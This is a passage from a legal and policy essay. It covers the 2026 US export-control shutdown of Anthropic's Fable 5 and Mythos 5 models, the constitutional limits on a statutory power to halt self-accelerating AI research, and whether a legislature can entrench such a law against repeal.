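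Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

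According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but stops a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working attack that Amazon's researchers had obtained, which would mean that the shutdown prevented very little harm.

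The case is strong evidence that discretion is fast. About a day passed between Jassy's warning and the shutdown, without any threshold, hearing or new law. The government also adjusted its remedy, restoring access for vetted organisations first. But it abandoned its policy just as fast, twice in one month. Anyone who relied on its 2 June promise not to require licences was wrong by 12 June, and anyone who then expected a long ban was wrong by 30 June.

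### Security or revenge

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American company. Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its refusal. A federal judge in California appeared unconvinced that the Pentagon had a reason other than retaliation for the label, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided appeals court panel in Washington later let the Pentagon exclude the company's models.

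After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out. The government put no export controls on other companies' models, though Anthropic said some could do what Fable 5 had done.

Some evidence also supports the official explanation. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said the administration had acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Late in June, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted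 partners at the government's request, so officials were worried about more than Anthropic. That request came before GPT-5.6's general release, however, while Anthropic received an order three days after its own release.

Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether he was seeing "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The evidence since then doesn't answer that question. The administration could have shown good faith in the way Posner and Vermeule describe, by having independent experts examine Amazon's report and publishing what they could. Instead, it presented its evidence to Anthropic orally and settled the matter in private letters.

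Political pressure built quickly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the order within two days. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his authority, evidence and criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). The pressure may have helped end a mistaken order. But a justified halt would meet the same pressure, and a president who can lift the halt with a letter would find it easy to give in.

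### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips to China, but never as broadly as in its letter to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

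Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation allows controls on exports that foreign military intelligence might use. The regulation covers particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the order applied to people from every country.

It is harder to say what Anthropic had exported. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

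| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees with access to them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain them | The letter restricted whole models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Regulators have long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

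Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible on its face but doubts that remote use is an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A user receives the model's answers but never sees its weights or source code, and the department itself wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology does not release it. Export rules also do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This weakens an argument the government might make, that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on huge numbers of its answers. Sanctions law would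 have been no safer as a legal basis, because it exempts "informational materials".

These doubts did not slow the shutdown. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic obeyed within hours while saying he was wrong. A customer, Legion LegalTech, a US firm with developers in Canada, filed the first lawsuit on 23 June (Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). It asked a court to cancel the order, which Lutnick withdrew a week later. A weak legal basis may be enough to sustain an order for a few weeks, but a company facing a long freeze would have much more reason to sue.

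### Why the same order would not stop automated research

The June order concerned the misuse of a product Anthropic had already released. Self-acceleration would happen inside a company, possibly with models no customer has ever used, and export law gives the government much less power there.

Suppose Lutnick sent the same letter to a company whose unreleased model was doing most of its research. Foreign employees would lose access to the model, but American employees could apparently keep using it on the company's computers in the United States. The order would apparently not restrict the model's own work either, because the model is not a foreign person. The more research the model did, the fewer employees the company would need, so the order would slow research least at the most automated companies. Closing the company's public services might even free computing power for more experiments.

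Such an order could considerably slow progress at a company that still depends on its foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that it might also keep out some of the people best able to fix the problem.

The government would also have less evidence. Amazon could test Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it, but an outside company cannot test a model it has no access to. Sudden shutdowns also discourage disclosure, as an automatic trigger would. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, expects them to make companies less cooperative and less open about flaws.

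### Proposals for a proper procedure

Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by law. Several writers have since proposed one. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes first publishing criteria for restricting a model, including how serious a flaw must be, how much notice the company gets and how it can appeal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess models, and the export control bureau could restrict one only on the Center's written finding. To issue an emergency order against a widely used product, the government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which it would have to send to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

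The 48-hour rule would have made the biggest difference in June, because Congress would have seen the evidence while both models were still offline. The 30-day limit would not have ended an order that lasted 18 days, though a known end date might have strengthened Anthropic's position in the talks. The required finding seems too strict. Officials feared attacks that had not yet happened, so they probably could not have acted, and they could not use the power against an acceleration that had not yet hurt anyone.

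In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a new agency that could act on a credible and acute threat before harm occurs. The agency would spend 72 hours verifying the threat, then issue a temporary order that would lapse unless it published a full decision within 30 days. It could order anything from a software fix to a complete suspension. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would already have tested the model before its release. But it would not have tested a model that a company kept for its own research, unless the law also required tests before internal use.

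Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter was on "very shaky legal ground", puts more weight on expertise. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) warns, as *Radical Optionality* does, that a government cannot acquire expertise quickly. The Center has roughly 30 staff, by Rasser's count. Bullock supports much of a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes the clause ruling out improvised orders like the one in June. The draft would give the Center $100 million a year and, like the later bill, require licensed auditors. Officials would then know more about a company's private models before an emergency.

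But Bullock would not pass the draft as written, because it would block too many state laws. He also points out that the draft leaves unclear what happens when an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate. If Congress left that gap, officials might learn of a dangerous acceleration much earlier and still have to look for a law that let them stop it.

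## Constitutional limits on conditional laws and delegated AI powers

A company facing a long halt of its research would ask a court to cancel the halt. In the United States, the outcome would depend partly on how Congress had worded the power to order it. A narrow clause could require development to stop "when the Secretary finds that AI leads half of a developer's research". A broad clause could let the Secretary "take any measure needed against dangerous acceleration". If Congress passed neither, the president would be left to issue an order under an old statute written for other purposes.

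The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not delegate that power, although it may let officials use some judgement in carrying out its laws. A narrow clause requiring a set response to AI self-acceleration would be contingent legislation, meaning that its operation depends on a later fact or on an official's finding of that fact. Courts have accepted such laws for more than 200 years.

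### Laws that wait for a fact

In 1810 Britain and France were at war, and both were seizing American merchant ships. Congress lifted its restrictions on trade with them, but provided that if one stopped violating American trade and the other did not follow within three months, the restrictions would revive against the other. The president first had to proclaim that one country had stopped. James Madison proclaimed in November that France had, so the restrictions on British goods revived in February 1811. Officials then seized the cargo of the *Aurora*, a ship from Liverpool. Its owner argued that Congress had given the president's proclamation the force of law. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court saw no reason why Congress could not revive a law conditionally. France was in fact still seizing American ships, and many historians think Napoleon had deceived Madison. A conditional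 law can be constitutional even if the official's finding is wrong.

The 1890 tariff law upheld in *Field v. Clark* (1892) left more to the president's judgement. It let in sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods free of duty. If a country that exported them charged duties on American products that the president deemed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and rates listed in the law then applied. The Court held that he was only establishing whether the condition set by Congress had been met. Two justices disagreed on this point because they thought that deciding what is unreasonable is more than finding a fact.

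In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a law that told the president to adjust a tariff, by no more than half, when it did not equalise the costs of producing something at home and abroad. Calvin Coolidge had used the law to raise the duty on barium dioxide, a chemical, from four cents a pound to six. The Court reasoned that Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow, and this became the general test for delegation.

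In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down two provisions of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a Depression-era statute. One let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, the Court objected that Congress had not stated when he should impose the ban or required him to make any finding first. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" that industries drafted for themselves, but did not define fair competition. *Schechter Poultry v. United States* concerned a code for New York's chicken trade, but the power covered almost the whole economy. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, who had voted to uphold the oil provision, called this one "delegation running riot".

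The Court set another limit in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). Congress had let the president sign a spending or tax law and then cancel individual items within five days, if he determined that this would reduce the deficit without harming the national interest. The Court ruled 6–3 that cancelling an item repealed part of a statute, which only a new statute can do. The government had relied on *Field*, but the Court saw three differences. The president's action under the tariff law depended on conditions that arose after Congress had passed it, while a president who cancelled an item within days of signing it relied on facts Congress already knew. The tariff law required him to act once he found those conditions, but he was free to leave a spending or tax item alone. Finally, acting under the tariff law carried out Congress's policy, while cancelling an item rejected it.

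The narrow AI clause resembles the law in *Field* on each point, since AI does not yet lead half of any known company's research and the Secretary would have no choice once it did. *Clinton* matters more for an escape clause. A president who could suspend a freeze just because he disliked it would be overriding Congress's decision. If he first had to find that a foreign rival was overtaking the frozen company, he would be applying an exception Congress had written.

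### A lenient test with critics on the Court

The Supreme Court has not used the nondelegation doctrine to strike down a federal law for giving the executive too much power since 1935. It came closest in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had required sex offenders to register and let the attorney general decide how the requirement applied to people convicted before the law passed. The Court upheld this 5–3, but Justice Samuel Alito, who supplied the fifth vote, said he would reconsider the Court's lenient test for delegation if a majority wanted to.

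Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. He would have required Congress to make the policy decisions itself, but he accepted that Congress may let officials fill in details, or write a rule whose application depends on facts that the executive finds. The narrow AI clause could therefore survive even his stricter test.

Opponents of broad delegation tried again by challenging a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers. Telephone companies must pay into it at a rate set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and Congress set no maximum. The rate had grown from under 4 percent of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37 percent. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the scheme 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make the general policy and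 the boundaries of the agency's power clear. In her reading, the law did this by allowing only "sufficient" contributions and by describing which services the fund may support and for whom.

Kagan also wrote that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action affects the whole economy than when it settles a narrow technical matter. A power to halt AI research would therefore need fairly detailed instructions. Her opinion also allows Congress to let an agency update a definition as technology changes. The law in that case describes the subsidised services as "evolving", and she noted that a programme limited to landlines would have become obsolete long ago. By the same reasoning, Congress could let a regulator revise how it counts AI-led research, provided the law stated what the count was for.

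Gorsuch dissented again, joined by Thomas and Alito, arguing that a tax without a rate or a cap failed even the lenient test. Legal writers disagree too. *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025) argues for stricter limits, while a post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, suggests that the majority saw less need for them because courts had already stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the law and begun to demand clear words from Congress before letting an agency use very large powers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, made a similar point in a separate opinion.

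### Large powers need clear words

The major questions doctrine is a way of reading statutes, not a limit on what Congress may delegate. It requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on its duty to base pollution limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". It read this as allowing limits that would shift the country's electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The words could have that meaning, but the Court doubted that Congress had settled such a large matter in a little-used provision. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the education secretary had tried to cancel about $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules during an emergency. The Court ruled against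 the government 6–3 in both cases.

In the loan case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett illustrated the idea with a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. Those words could cover an overnight trip to an amusement park, but few parents would think they had authorised one.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court considered how the doctrine applies to a president's emergency powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Trump used it to impose tariffs on nearly every country. On 20 February the Court held 6–3 that the Act does not authorise any tariffs, but the six justices in the majority disagreed on the reasons.

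| Justices | Does the 1977 Act allow tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and the Act is not clear enough |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Nobody needs it, because an ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not apply to foreign affairs, and the Act is clear anyway |

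Roberts gave several reasons for doubt. No president had used the Act for tariffs in almost half a century, and when Congress delegates tariff power it usually sets limits, such as a maximum of 15 percent for 150 days. The government predicted that the tariffs would cut deficits by $4 trillion, about nine times the sum in the student loan case. The government also argued that courts should read emergency laws generously because nobody can foresee emergencies. Roberts rejected this, writing that "there is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine."

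Kagan reached the same result from the text. The Act pairs nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", with eleven kinds of transaction, giving 99 possible actions. She doubted that "regulate importation" covers raising revenue, because none of the other 98 actions does.

Even the three justices who applied the doctrine disagreed about what it is. Gorsuch sees it as a safeguard that keeps lawmaking in Congress, so he wants explicit authorisation for any extraordinary power. Barrett treats it as part of working out a text's most natural meaning, so less obvious clues can be enough to show authorisation. She is sceptical of new rules requiring Congress to speak more clearly than usual, but does not claim that courts necessarily lack the power to adopt them.

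*The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous, which is a fair reading of the tariff case, since only three justices relied on it there. But the three dissenters have applied it to domestic regulation, so six justices still seem to accept it when the government restricts a company at home. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) suggests that the ruling may affect delegated powers well beyond trade and that the doctrine's future is far from settled.

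Thomas and Gorsuch also disagreed about nondelegation. Thomas thinks the doctrine covers only rules under which the government can take someone's life, liberty or property, and that Congress may freely delegate its power over foreign trade. A regulator who wrote rules for halting research inside the United States, enforced by fines or prison, would probably be using power that he thinks Congress must keep. He would probably allow Congress to delegate controls on exporting a model. Gorsuch replied that the Constitution calls all of Congress's listed powers legislative, without separating foreign from domestic ones.

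### Who may make the finding

A court can strike down even a well-drafted trigger if the law gives the wrong official the power to activate it. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act originally required the president to order whatever automatic budget cuts the comptroller general, who heads GAO, specified in a report. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that this was unconstitutional because Congress could remove the comptroller general. Judging the facts and applying the law to them is executive work, which an officer who answers to Congress may not do. Justice Byron White dissented, seeing no real danger of congressional control because removal required a resolution that the president could veto.

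The Act let Congress vote on the cuts itself as a fallback, and Congress used this to confirm the first round within weeks. An AI law could include a similar fallback in case a court rejected its main trigger. GAO could also measure AI research and publish the results, but its report could not start a freeze unless an executive branch official adopted the finding. After the Court's 2026 ruling on independent agencies, the president could probably dismiss the head of any agency that made the finding. The law can set a deadline for the finding, but it can't easily give the decision to someone outside a reluctant president's control.

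Congress also cannot reserve the decision for one of its own houses. Immigration law once let the attorney general allow a deportable person to stay, and let either house overrule him. In 1975 the House overruled him for six people, including Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress therefore could not let the Senate alone lift an AI freeze, or let the House alone impose one after the Secretary had refused. It could make every freeze expire after 90 days unless a new law extended it, because the freeze would then end without any action by Congress.

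A third restriction limits the power a law can give to private bodies, which matters if an auditor's finding is to start or end a freeze. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the whole industry. It objected that private people with interests of their own were governing their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

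The telephone case shows how much help an agency may accept. A private company estimates what the subsidies will cost, and the FCC uses its figures to set the contribution rate. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Supreme Court answered that the arrangement's legality depends on whether the private body's recommendation can take effect without the agency's approval, not on how often the agency rejects it.

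The *FRONTIER Act* seems to respect this limit, because its auditors refer a dangerous model to the Secretary of Commerce, who makes the decision. A law would be much riskier if the auditor's finding itself stopped the research, or if the regulator's silence counted as consent. The Court did accept FCC rules that treat the published rate as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days, because the agency had already reviewed the estimates before publishing it.

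The hypothetical law with the 60 percent trigger has a related weakness, because an outside auditor's certificate alone can end its freeze. The regulator should have to review the certificate and lift the freeze by its own order. If the auditor had a stake in a rival company, the company under the freeze could also object that the process was unfair.

### How the three clauses would fare

Courts would also have to decide what each clause means. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended its 40-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means. They still give weight to an agency's findings of fact, and they mainly check that an agency has stayed within its power when Congress has expressly let it define a term.

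Under the narrow clause, how many tasks AI led would be a question of fact, but what "leads" means would be a question of law. AI companies already count this in different ways, so the definition could decide the case. A judge might hold that a person leads any project whose results she approves, in which case the freeze would never begin. Congress could prevent this by defining "leads" in the law or telling the Secretary to define it after public comment. It should also define "development", since a court might doubt that Congress meant to stop a company from repairing a security flaw.

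Some precedents favour the broad clause. The Court has upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest", and in 1976 it upheld fees on imported oil under a law that let the president take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports. But that law concerned foreign trade and required an investigation and a finding first. The broad AI clause does not define "dangerous acceleration" or limit the measures the Secretary may take. A court might strike it down, but would more probably read it narrowly, letting the Secretary demand records or order a short pause but not a long halt across the industry. Gorsuch would presumably want Congress to have mentioned such a halt. Barrett might accept other signs that Congress had intended one, such as a long debate about halting research before it passed the clause.

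Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* avoids most of these problems. It names the measures, defines the risk and limits each final order to 90 days. Congress could add acceleration to the definition of the risk without making the power vague.

An order under an old statute would be the weakest of the three. The 1977 Act, for example, lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Cutting off a model's foreign customers would fit those words better than tariffs did, although the dispute over the Anthropic order shows that even this use is contestable. Stopping Americans from using an American company's computers for research would hardly fit at all.

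The likely votes also depend on the kind of statute. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson have read some broad domestic laws as granting wide powers, but the other six justices would probably apply the major questions doctrine to a domestic halt. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito might support a halt that concerned foreign affairs. Roberts wrote that tariffs belong to Congress alone but left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that involve foreign affairs, so he or Barrett could well decide the case.

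| Basis for the halt | Closest precedent | Main weakness | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When the Secretary finds that AI leads half..." | *Field v. Clark* | The meaning of "leads" | Good |
| "Any measure needed against dangerous acceleration" | *Schechter* against it, the 1976 oil case for it | No limit on the measures | Fair for small steps, poor for a long halt |
| Order under an old statute | *Learning Resources* | Congress never mentioned AI research | Poor at home, uncertain for foreign access |

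The narrow clause is the safest in court, but it also depends most on a good indicator. Judges would accept a precise number even if Congress had chosen it badly, and that number would determine whether research stopped or continued.

The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days on a doubtful legal basis, and the tariffs lasted much longer. Trump announced the first of them in February 2025, and a trade court ruled against them that May, but they stayed in force during the appeals. The government collected more than $200 billion before the Supreme Court ruled, according to The Regulatory Review. An unlawful AI halt could also last for months if courts left it in place during the lawsuit. But companies would know that courts might strike it down at any time, so they would have less reason to reorganise their research around it.

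### Delegated powers in the European Union

The EU treaties set some of these limits. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legislators may let the European Commission supplement or amend the "non-essential elements" of a law. They must state the aims, content, scope and duration of the power, and settle the essential elements themselves. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold, currently 10²⁵ operations, and uses Article 290 to let the Commission change that threshold.

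Either the European Parliament or the Council can block such a change alone if the law provides for it. This is close to the veto that *Chadha* forbids the US Congress to use. Under the AI Act, each has three months to object and can extend this by another three. That gives legislators more control than Congress has over an agency, but the review could be too slow in an acceleration.

Emergency orders against particular companies raise a different issue, because EU courts have been wary since 1958 of giving agencies wide discretion. In 2014 the Court of Justice nevertheless upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling, a way of betting that prices will fall, when it threatens financial stability. Legislators had specified when the regulator could act, whom it had to consult and how long a ban could last before renewal. A European power to halt automated AI research would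 probably need conditions at least as exact.

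## Whether a legislature can bind its successors

A later Congress could repeal a law that halted automated AI research, even if every court had upheld it. Lawyers use the term "entrenchment" for attempts to prevent this by making a law harder to repeal or amend than ordinary laws. British and American judges have traditionally refused to let legislatures entrench laws by ordinary statute, though some scholars think the judges are wrong.

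### The traditional rule

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone argued that no Parliament can bind a later one, because Parliament is sovereign and has no superior, and an earlier Parliament that could bind a later one would be its superior. A. V. Dicey, whose 1885 book became the standard account of the British constitution, put it more bluntly: "There is no law that Parliament cannot change."

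American courts adopted the rule. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) quotes an 1853 opinion in which the Supreme Court wrote that no legislature can "disarm their successors" of powers the people have given to the legislature. For example, Ohio's legislature agreed in 1846 to establish the seat of Mahoning County permanently at Canfield if local people provided land and $5,000 for public buildings, which they did. In 1874 it moved the seat to Youngstown anyway. The Supreme Court allowed the move in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) because each legislature has the same power over public matters as the one before it. For the same reason, if two federal statutes conflict, the later one prevails.

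### An argument for letting legislatures bind the future

The best-known attack on the rule is by Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, written nine years before their defence of executive discretion. Their argument has five premises:

1. A legislature can write a lock that later majorities cannot simply remove.
2. Such locks can do good.
3. Nothing in the US Constitution forbids them.
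4. They limit later majorities no more objectionably than many ordinary laws do.
5. They are no more open to abuse than a legislature's other powers.

To support the first premise, Posner and Vermeule imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to lift the ban. A simple majority could repeal the two-thirds clause first and then the ban, so the clause must require two thirds to repeal either the ban or the clause itself. A later majority could still tell the park police to ignore cyclists, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". Posner and Vermeule answer that courts already have to recognise evasions of every other kind of law.

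Most of the benefits they describe come from commitment. Lenders may charge a government less interest if it cannot easily repudiate its debts. Legislators who agree on an unpopular policy can also protect themselves from local pressure to abandon it later.

On the third premise, they point out that the Constitution gives Congress its powers without dividing them between one Congress and the next. Blackstone's appeal to equality doesn't settle the question, because a rule that lets every legislature bind its successors also treats them all alike. Everyone also accepts that Congress may pass a law that expires on a fixed date, even though the date prevents a later Congress from keeping the law by doing nothing.

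The fourth premise rests on another example about a park. Suppose a Congress that dislikes cycling replaces the park's concrete paths with gravel. A later majority that wants bicycles has to pay for new concrete, and nobody thinks imposing that cost is unconstitutional. Posner and Vermeule see no reason to treat a legal obstacle differently from a physical one.

However, any majority that wants bicycles enough can pay for concrete, while a two-thirds clause lets just over a third of the legislators block a change no matter what the majority offers. The law professor Michael Klarman had also argued in 1997 that a majority cannot govern the present without affecting the future, but need not try to control the future directly. That objection is weaker against an AI law, because AI companies would prepare for a halt now only if they expected the law to last.

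As for abuse, Posner and Vermeule note that a reckless majority can already abolish the army or give away the treasury. Lobbyists might pay more for a law that is hard to repeal, but they would spend less defending it.

### Replies from critics

Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce a lock against a later legislature. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, argues that this omission makes their case incoherent. If no court would enforce the clause requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal the bicycle ban, a simple majority could repeal it. Sterk also fears that locks would be unfair to later generations and useful to special interests.

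Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, argue that the Constitution prohibits one Congress from binding another. Each house may "determine the Rules of its Proceedings", and they infer from this that every Congress must have full control over how it passes laws. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, finds this circular. If an earlier Congress can set rules for a later one, the later one lacks full control, but if it cannot, the earlier one lacks full control. The clause does not specify whose control should take priority. Doran makes the same objection to arguments from majority rule, since both Congresses represent a majority.

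Doran still thinks a strict lock would fail in practice, because Congress judges its own procedures. If a later majority declares that it has passed a repeal, others can't easily dispute it. This is partly because the Supreme Court, in *Field v. Clark* (1892), accepted the signatures of the two houses' presiding officers as proof that a bill had passed. Posner and Vermeule could answer that a properly passed law may still be void, as a law against free speech would be. But a court would have to overturn more than a century of precedent to strike down a repeal on that ground.

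The US Senate has shown how a simple majority can get around a rule meant to bind it. Senate rules require two thirds of those voting to end debate on a change to the rules. In 2013 and 2017, simple majorities avoided that requirement and made it easier to confirm the president's nominees.

### Binding people who will know more

Courts could abandon the traditional rule, so it matters whether they should. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, because the dead have no right to govern the living. James Madison replied that people would fight over property rights whenever laws were about to expire. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, describes the same tension, in which entrenchment makes law predictable but frustrates majorities.

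In the case of AI, the strongest objection to entrenchment is Julian Eule's, quoted by Doran, that it "prevents those with the greatest knowledge of societal needs from acting". Legislators who voted for an AI freeze in 2027 would be guessing which indicator to trust and which remedy would help, while their successors might have watched several months of an actual acceleration.

Legislators who know more can still be tempted to abandon a good law, though. The officials in Kydland and Prescott's model know everything relevant and still abandon the best plan. Binding a later majority would therefore help when it is tempted and do harm when it has learned that the law is mistaken. During an acceleration both would probably happen at once, and legislators who cited new evidence might also be afraid of losing to China.

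Roberts and Chemerinsky worry instead that the earlier majority may be radical and temporary. If Congress passed an AI law in the weeks after a serious accident, a lock could preserve a panicked decision. If Elster is right that people in politics mostly bind others, legislators who voted for the lock might have little reason to worry about its rigidity.

Doran concludes that how firmly a legislature should bind its successors depends on the subject. A promise to repay debt should be firm, while policy on national security should change with circumstances. A response to self-accelerating AI needs to be firm enough that companies prepare for it, and flexible enough to change if the danger differs from what the legislature expected.

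### Britain's two-thirds rule

The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 set elections for the House of Commons every five years. The usual route to an earlier election required the votes of 434 members, two thirds of all seats, according to the Institute for Government's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011*. In April 2017 Theresa May asked for an early election and won the vote by 522 to 13, so the rule did not stop her.

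The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 did stop Boris Johnson from holding an election when he wanted one. On 9 September 2019 a law took effect that required him to ask the European Union to delay Brexit if he had no agreed deal by 19 October. He wanted an election on 15 October, which, according to the DCU Brexit Institute (2019), might have given him a majority in time to repeal that law. His three attempts to call an election all failed, although each won a majority of those voting: 298 votes to 56, 293 to 47 and, on 28 October, 299 to 70 (City A.M., *When will we have a UK general election*).

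The next day Johnson's government introduced a short bill that set an election for 12 December. Like any ordinary bill, it needed only a simple majority. It passed the Commons the same day by 438 votes to 20 and became law on 31 October. Johnson won the election, and Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in 2022.

The two-thirds rule delayed the election by about eight weeks, a period that included the Brexit deadline, although people often cite this story as proof that such rules are worthless. Bush (2019), in *Would an early general election mean the Fixed-term Parliaments Act is a failure?*, argued that the Act was working, since in practice a prime minister needed the main opposition party's consent for an early election. The final vote supports this argument, because the bill got four more votes than the two-thirds rule would have required. The rule may not fully explain the delay, however.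 Fewer than half of all members voted for an election in September, so an ordinary bill might also have failed then if those who abstained had opposed it.

The 2011 Act also did not protect itself from change, because its two-thirds rule applied to a motion for an election, not to a bill that changed the law. British judges have suggested that Parliament could go further. In *Jackson v. Attorney General* (2005), supporters of fox hunting challenged a ban that the Commons had passed without the consent of the House of Lords. The Commons had used a procedure created in 1911, which a 1949 law had made faster. The challengers argued that the 1949 law was invalid because the Commons had used the 1911 procedure to change that same procedure.

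All nine judges rejected the challenge. Lord Steyn added that Parliament could redefine how it makes laws for a particular purpose, for instance by requiring a two-thirds majority in both houses. Baroness Hale thought that if Parliament can make some laws easier to pass, it may well be able to make others harder. On this view, a later Parliament would keep all its power but would have to follow the prescribed procedure. Neither remark was necessary to decide the case, so later courts need not follow them. A clause in a British AI law requiring a two-thirds majority for repeal might therefore not hold, though it would be more likely to hold than the same clause in an American law.

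### Breaking a promise and paying for it

A US government can make a promise costly to break by putting it in a contract. In the 1980s regulators lacked the money to close all the failing savings banks, so they persuaded healthier ones to take them over. In return, they let the buyers count goodwill towards the capital they had to hold. Goodwill was roughly the amount by which a failed bank's debts exceeded its assets. In 1989 Congress largely ended this treatment, which left many buyers with too little capital.

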